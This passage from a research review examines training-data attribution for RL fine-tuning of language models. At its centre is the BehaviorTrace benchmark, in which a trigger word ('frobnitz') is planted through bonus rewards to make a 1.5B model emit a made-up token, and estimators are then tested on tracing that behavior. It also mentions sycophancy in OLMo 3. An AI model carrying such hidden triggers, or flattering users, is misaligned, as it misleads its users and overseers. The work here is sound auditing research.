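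Prompts can be selected using a model's hidden states (its internal activations), without gradients or answers. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, have the model write one response to each prompt and average the activations over all layers at the start and the end of its reasoning. The prompt's score is the length of the difference between these two vectors. A greedy procedure then picks prompts by multiplying each score (on a log scale) by the prompt's distance from those already chosen, to avoid near-duplicates. On mathematics and medical questions, with models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and very small training sets, this method beat other selection rules that need no training or answers.

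The method suits fields such as medicine, where writing reference answers is expensive, because experts need to answer only the selected questions. But it never uses the answer, so a prompt gets the same score whether its answer key is right or wrong, even though the two keys would train the model in different directions. *Angles Don't Lie* reports that the angles between hidden states correlate with the resulting gradients, so such signals may well indicate how strongly a prompt can affect the model, but whether the effect is good depends on the reward and the target.

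### Does better training show that the scores are correct?

Selection can work even when the scores are only roughly right. When CROPI used GSM8K problems for validation, 71 of its 100 highest-scored prompts came from GSM8K's training set at the start, and 99 did after 800 steps. Much of the gain on that benchmark might come from training on the right kind of problem. A rule that picks prompts whose text resembles the validation problems would need no gradients, but CROPI's experiments don't include one.

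The coin-flip test is better evidence, because the corrupted prompts are known to have an expected gradient of zero, and GradAlign selects few of them. This shows that the scores can separate useless prompts from useful ones. The test doesn't check whether a prompt with twice the score has twice the effect, which cosine similarity isn't designed to measure. Yang and colleagues found that cosine similarity selected better training data than the dot product, even though the dot product is the first-order estimate of influence, so a score that selects better data can still be a less accurate estimate of influence.

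A prompt can also score high but have almost no leave-one-out effect, because near-identical prompts can replace it, as with duplicate examples under TracIn. CROPI's highest-scoring prompts were indeed less varied than random ones, and the model's outputs also became less varied during training.

CROPI did not check its scores by removing high-scored prompts and retraining. When a tenth of the data was chosen at random instead of by score, accuracy after 1,000 steps was 2.2 points lower, so the scores do help to select a useful subset. But they are computed from gradients whose similarity lists matched those from fresh rollouts less than a third of the time, which gives little reason to trust the ranking of any particular prompt.

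## How can a true attribution in reinforcement learning be told from a false one?

Most of the methods above improved training when researchers used them to choose data. To check whether a score also finds the cause of a behavior, researchers need a behavior whose cause they already know. Nautiyal planted such a behavior and built BehaviorTrace, an open set of tests, around it. BehaviorTrace tests existing estimators and does not propose a new one.

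### A behavior with a known cause

Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up token "QZXBT". Training began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples, to give GRPO something to reinforce. It continued with 1,000 steps of GRPO, each with four prompts and four rollouts per prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the rollouts received an 8-point bonus if they contained the token. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus.

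Over three random seeds, the finished models produced the token on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but didn't ask for the token.

To confirm the cause, Nautiyal retrained without the boosted rollouts in an earlier, closely matched setup. The share of test prompts that triggered the token fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds. With 20 prompts, those drops amount to seven, three and six answers, so the drop of three would be weak evidence by itself. Removing equally many other rollouts at random did not change the share on any seed, which shows that merely disturbing a run was not enough to change the outcome.

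The check has two gaps. It does not directly cover runs where the bonus stopped at step 200, because the earlier setup gave the bonus throughout training. The warm-up also explains part of the behavior, because on seed 0, the model retrained without the boosted rollouts still produced the token on about 65% of the prompts.

### Gradient size without a target

The first test used one saved gradient per training step. Nautiyal ranked all rollouts separately by each of several scores, took as many from the top of each ranking as there were boosted rollouts (roughly 1,400 to 1,500 out of 16,000), and measured the share that were boosted. The main score was the cosine similarity between the step's gradient and the gradient of producing the token. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked the rollouts by gradient size alone, without a target function.

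| Steps searched | Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Similarity to the behavior | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| All 1,000 | Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| All 1,000 | Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| First 200 | Similarity to the behavior | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.460 |
| First 200 | Gradient size only | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.450 |
| First 200 | Chance | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

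Over the whole run, similarity reaches more than four times chance, but gradient size alone reaches 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. On two of the three seeds, gradient size matches or beats every score that uses a target, including versions of TracIn and TRAK. Within the first 200 steps, all the methods are within 0.03 of chance.

A simpler control is to pick rollouts at random from the first fifth of training. All the boosted rollouts lie there, so this finds them at five times the rate of picking at random from the whole run. None of the rankings of the whole run did that well.

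GRPO's normalization explains why gradient size works. If the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts differ, the squared advantages always add up to the same number:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{\sum_i(r_i-\text{mean})^2}{\text{std}^2}=G.$$

When one rollout in a group of four gets a bonus, its advantage is 1.73 and the others' are −0.58, whether the bonus is 8 points or 0.08. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. If individual rollouts' gradients are similar in length and roughly perpendicular, the length of a step's gradient grows with the square root of the number of groups whose rewards varied, so ranking steps by gradient length amounts to ranking them by the number of such groups.

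The rewards varied because of the planted bonus. When all four rollouts contain the token, each gets the bonus with a probability of one half, so their rewards differ seven times out of eight. After step 200 the bonus stops, and most of the variation presumably stops with it. A large gradient therefore shows that a step trained the model, but doesn't identify what the model learned from it. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would not help, because the advantages in the example would then be 6, −2, −2 and −2, and the boosted groups would stand out even more.

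The test could hardly have succeeded within a step, because all 16 rollouts shared one saved gradient. A method could only rank a step higher when it happened to contain more boosted rollouts, and even a perfect ranking of the steps would have scored only 0.55 to 0.58.

The setup makes the task harder still because most of the rollouts that did not receive the bonus also contained the token. Half of the early rollouts were eligible, and 43–47% of all early rollouts received the bonus, which implies that about nine in ten contained the token. A coin flip decided which of those earned the bonus, so no score based only on the text can identify them. The advantage does carry this information, and Nautiyal notes that searching for the token and checking the advantage nearly reproduces the list of boosted rollouts without any gradients.

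### Fluency and unstable verdicts

A second test computed a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs contained no text, so Nautiyal generated new groups of responses from the checkpoint at step 100 and tested whether a score ranks responses with the token above responses to the same prompt without it. This task is different and easier, because the score only has to detect the behavior, not identify the rollouts that trained the model to produce it.

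The gradient scores did no better than fluency, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to a response's tokens. On seed 2, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, gradient size had 0.721, and the two versions of gradient similarity had 0.669 and 0.652. On the other two seeds, fluency reached 0.78 to 0.80, while the gradient scores ranged from about 0.49 to 0.73.

This happened because the model had nearly finished learning the behavior. By step 100, 82–93% of its responses contained the token, so the model gave a low probability to responses without it. Any score that tracks fluency will therefore seem to detect the behavior. The effect was weakest on seed 2, where the fewest responses contained the token, as we would expect from this explanation.

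Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that a linear fit on fluency could predict. Nautiyal also used a stricter target, the gradient of a sentence containing the token minus the gradient of the same sentence with an ordinary word in its place. The table shows the resulting AUCs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
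| Gradient size | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Seed 1 alone would suggest that the gradient's direction identifies the behavior and its size does not, while seed 0 alone would suggest the opposite. Nautiyal had decided in advance that success required direction to clearly beat both chance and size, and none of the seeds met that criterion.

The result can change even without retraining. With a fresh set of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is not distinguishable from chance. The confidence intervals don't include this variation because they come from resampling within one set of responses. The AUC averages 0.54 over the five sets that Nautiyal generated from the three models, with a standard error of about 0.04, so there may be a weak signal, but these data can't establish it.

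### A signal in the trigger token

One result held on all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the trigger token alone with two targets, one taken from places where the token occurred in the model's own responses and the other from a reply constructed to begin with the token.

| Seed | Similarity to target from real responses | Similarity to constructed target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.230 | −0.027 |
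| 1 | +0.114 | +0.002 |
| 2 | +0.295 | −0.111 |

The context of the target matters, because on seed 2 the constructed target points in the wrong direction. An auditor who writes an example of a behavior and uses its gradient as the target could rank the responsible rollouts last.

The signal disappears in the gradient of a whole response, as dilution would predict. In a response of 100 tokens with unrelated gradients of equal size, the trigger token's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the total, so a similarity of 0.23 would shrink to about 0.02. Compressing each gradient to 128 numbers would add noise of about 0.09, enough to hide the similarity. BehaviorTrace keeps 65,536 numbers, which would add noise of about 0.004 by the same estimate.

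This makes scores for single tokens or short passages worth trying. However, the test shows only that the gradient of producing the token is similar across responses, which is necessary for tracing the behavior but doesn't identify the rollouts that taught it. Some of the similarity may also be automatic, because the model uses the same row of parameters to read and to write the token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the constructed target involves the same row.

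### A procedure for testing an attribution

Nautiyal turns these results into a checklist, which does not include the first two steps below. The first step comes from Rege, who treats the three choices as independent, and the second comes from the experiment's design.

1. State what the score attributes (a token, a rollout or a prompt), what happens to later data when that unit is removed, and which target function should change.
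2. Confirm the cause by retraining without the suspected data. Compare this with removing an equal amount of random data.
3. Check that the saved gradients cover the parameters involved. An earlier version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536 parameters, which covered about 43 tokens' rows and left out the trigger.
4. Build the target from responses in which the behavior actually occurs.
5. Calculate the result expected by chance and the best result possible with the saved data, and only then set a threshold for success.
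6. Rank the same data by gradient size alone. The attribution method has to do better.
7. Rank them by fluency alone, and repeat the analysis after controlling for fluency.
8. Repeat everything with several training seeds and several sets of generated responses.

Runs also need checking before anyone analyzes them. One of Nautiyal's runs had silently resumed from an old checkpoint, mixing the records of two attempts. The error was found by comparing the number of rollouts with the number expected.

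The study tested only one model with 1.5 billion parameters, one planted token and one algorithm. The tests on individual rollouts used regenerated responses from a single checkpoint, and at that level only the similarity score went through the fluency controls. Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause in a few early steps, whereas sycophancy in OLMo 3 seems to be spread over its training data, so the results are weak evidence about behaviors of that kind. Attribution might work well with a larger model or a better estimator, but the link between gradient size and varying rewards follows from GRPO's formula, so the control for size is needed at any scale.

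### Scores for the wrong optimizer

Even without these confounds, a score can be wrong because its formula describes a different training algorithm. The derivations above assume plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Apart from small corrections, Adam updates the parameters as follows, where $g_t$ is the batch gradient and all operations apply to each parameter separately:

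$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives a larger step to parameters whose gradients are usually small. *OptiSelect* (2026) points out that TracIn ignores this rescaling, which can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose an example pushes two parameters by $(0.5,\,-0.02)$ and the target's gradient is $(1,\,1)$. The gradient dot product is +0.48. If $\sqrt{v_t}$ is 1 for the first parameter and 0.01 for the second, Adam rescales the push to $(0.5,\,-2)$, and the dot product becomes −1.5.

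The average $m_t$ also spreads each gradient's effect over many steps. With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$, only a tenth of that effect comes in the gradient's own step. When the rewards within each group are all equal, a GRPO step has a gradient of zero, but Adam still moves the parameters because of earlier gradients.

Deng and colleagues measured how this mismatch affects influence estimates in supervised training. They deleted single examples from single steps, continued training with AdamW on the recorded data, and compared the true effects with two estimates. One estimate propagates the effect of the deletion through the later steps using plain gradient descent, like the optimization half of RL-IF, and the other uses AdamW. The table gives the estimates' rank correlations with the true effects.

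| Model | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

A lower learning rate reduces the error from the first-order approximation, so the mismatch between formula and optimizer accounts for more of the remaining error. But matching the formula to the optimizer is not enough by itself. Nautiyal used a learning rate of 0.000005, close to the one at which the matched formula reached only 0.276 on Llama. Deng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where data that changes during training would add further error.

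The true value of an example may also depend on the optimizer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, used retraining to estimate each example's average contribution over many subsets of the data, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be estimation noise, which could be measured by comparing two independent estimates for the same optimizer.

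Developers cannot easily correct the mismatch afterwards. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, explains that the correction needs Adam's averages from the training step that used the example. Developers must also apply it before random compression, which mixes the parameters together. A log of compressed gradients is therefore not enough to recover a score that accounts for Adam.

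### Clipping and chance

PPO's clipping adds its own error because it makes the gradient jump. Deleting one rollout can restore a clipped token's gradient, but a derivative calculated from the recorded run is zero for that token, so it doesn't reflect this change. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by using the version of PPO that has a distance penalty instead of clipping. That option isn't open to developers who train with clipping and make several updates per batch.

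Randomness in training also limits what retraining can confirm. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that random initialization and batch order often have a larger effect than any single example. In reinforcement learning, the rollouts add more randomness.

The planted behavior's final strength was 100%, 40% and 70% across three seeds, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If unpaired runs vary this much, detecting an effect of 30 points at twice its standard error takes about eight runs with the data and eight without. Detecting an effect of one point takes about 7,200 of each. This is why Liu and colleagues removed thousands of samples at a time in their retraining test, which still took 9,600 short training runs per robot.

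Fixing the random seed helps only while the two runs stay close. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that small changes can lead training to quite different parameters, and that removing one example can shift when every later example appears. They instead define influence as the change in the distribution of results over many runs. An example might then matter by making the results more variable, even if it leaves the average the same.

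A rollout adds another difficulty because it exists in only one run. One can still keep everything up to that rollout and average over many possible continuations, as Rege's definition does. This measures whether the rollout made a behavior more likely, which is more stable than whether it was decisive in the actual run.

### Why a filter can work without finding the cause

Attribution scores need much less accuracy for filtering than for explanation. Suppose half of 512 rollouts each help by one unit, the other half each harm by one unit, and a score gets the sign right 55% of the time. Training on all of them gains nothing. Dropping those with negative scores leaves about 141 helpful rollouts and 115 harmful ones, for a net gain of about 26 units.

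An attribution score that beats chance can still miss most of the rollouts that caused a behavior. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts taught the model the behavior, and the score ranks a responsible rollout above one that isn't 62% of the time, about as well as gradient direction did on its better seeds. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the 100 top-ranked rollouts will include only about three of the responsible ones.

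The filter's target may also be unrelated to the behavior someone wants to explain. I-PPO keeps rollouts whose gradients agree with reference solutions. Shu and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO plus a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution. On mathematics, the two performed comparably, with I-PPO slightly ahead overall. A model that scores only the text can therefore bring much of the same benefit. I-PPO's gains are evidence that it can select good solutions, but not that it can trace a behavior to its source.

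Filtering also benefits from estimating effects only a short way ahead. Deng and colleagues selected data during training by scoring each example on its estimated effect a few steps later. In four supervised settings, this worked as well as or better than scoring over the whole run, because errors had less time to build up. But a method with such a short horizon cannot find a cause from much earlier in training, which is why the local method of Hu and colleagues speeds up training but missed the planted cause.

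A filter designed to raise the return can keep the rollouts that cause an unwanted behavior. Each boosted rollout earned 8 extra points, so such a filter would tend to keep these rollouts and drop those that made the token less likely. Both the reward and the planted behavior would then increase faster.
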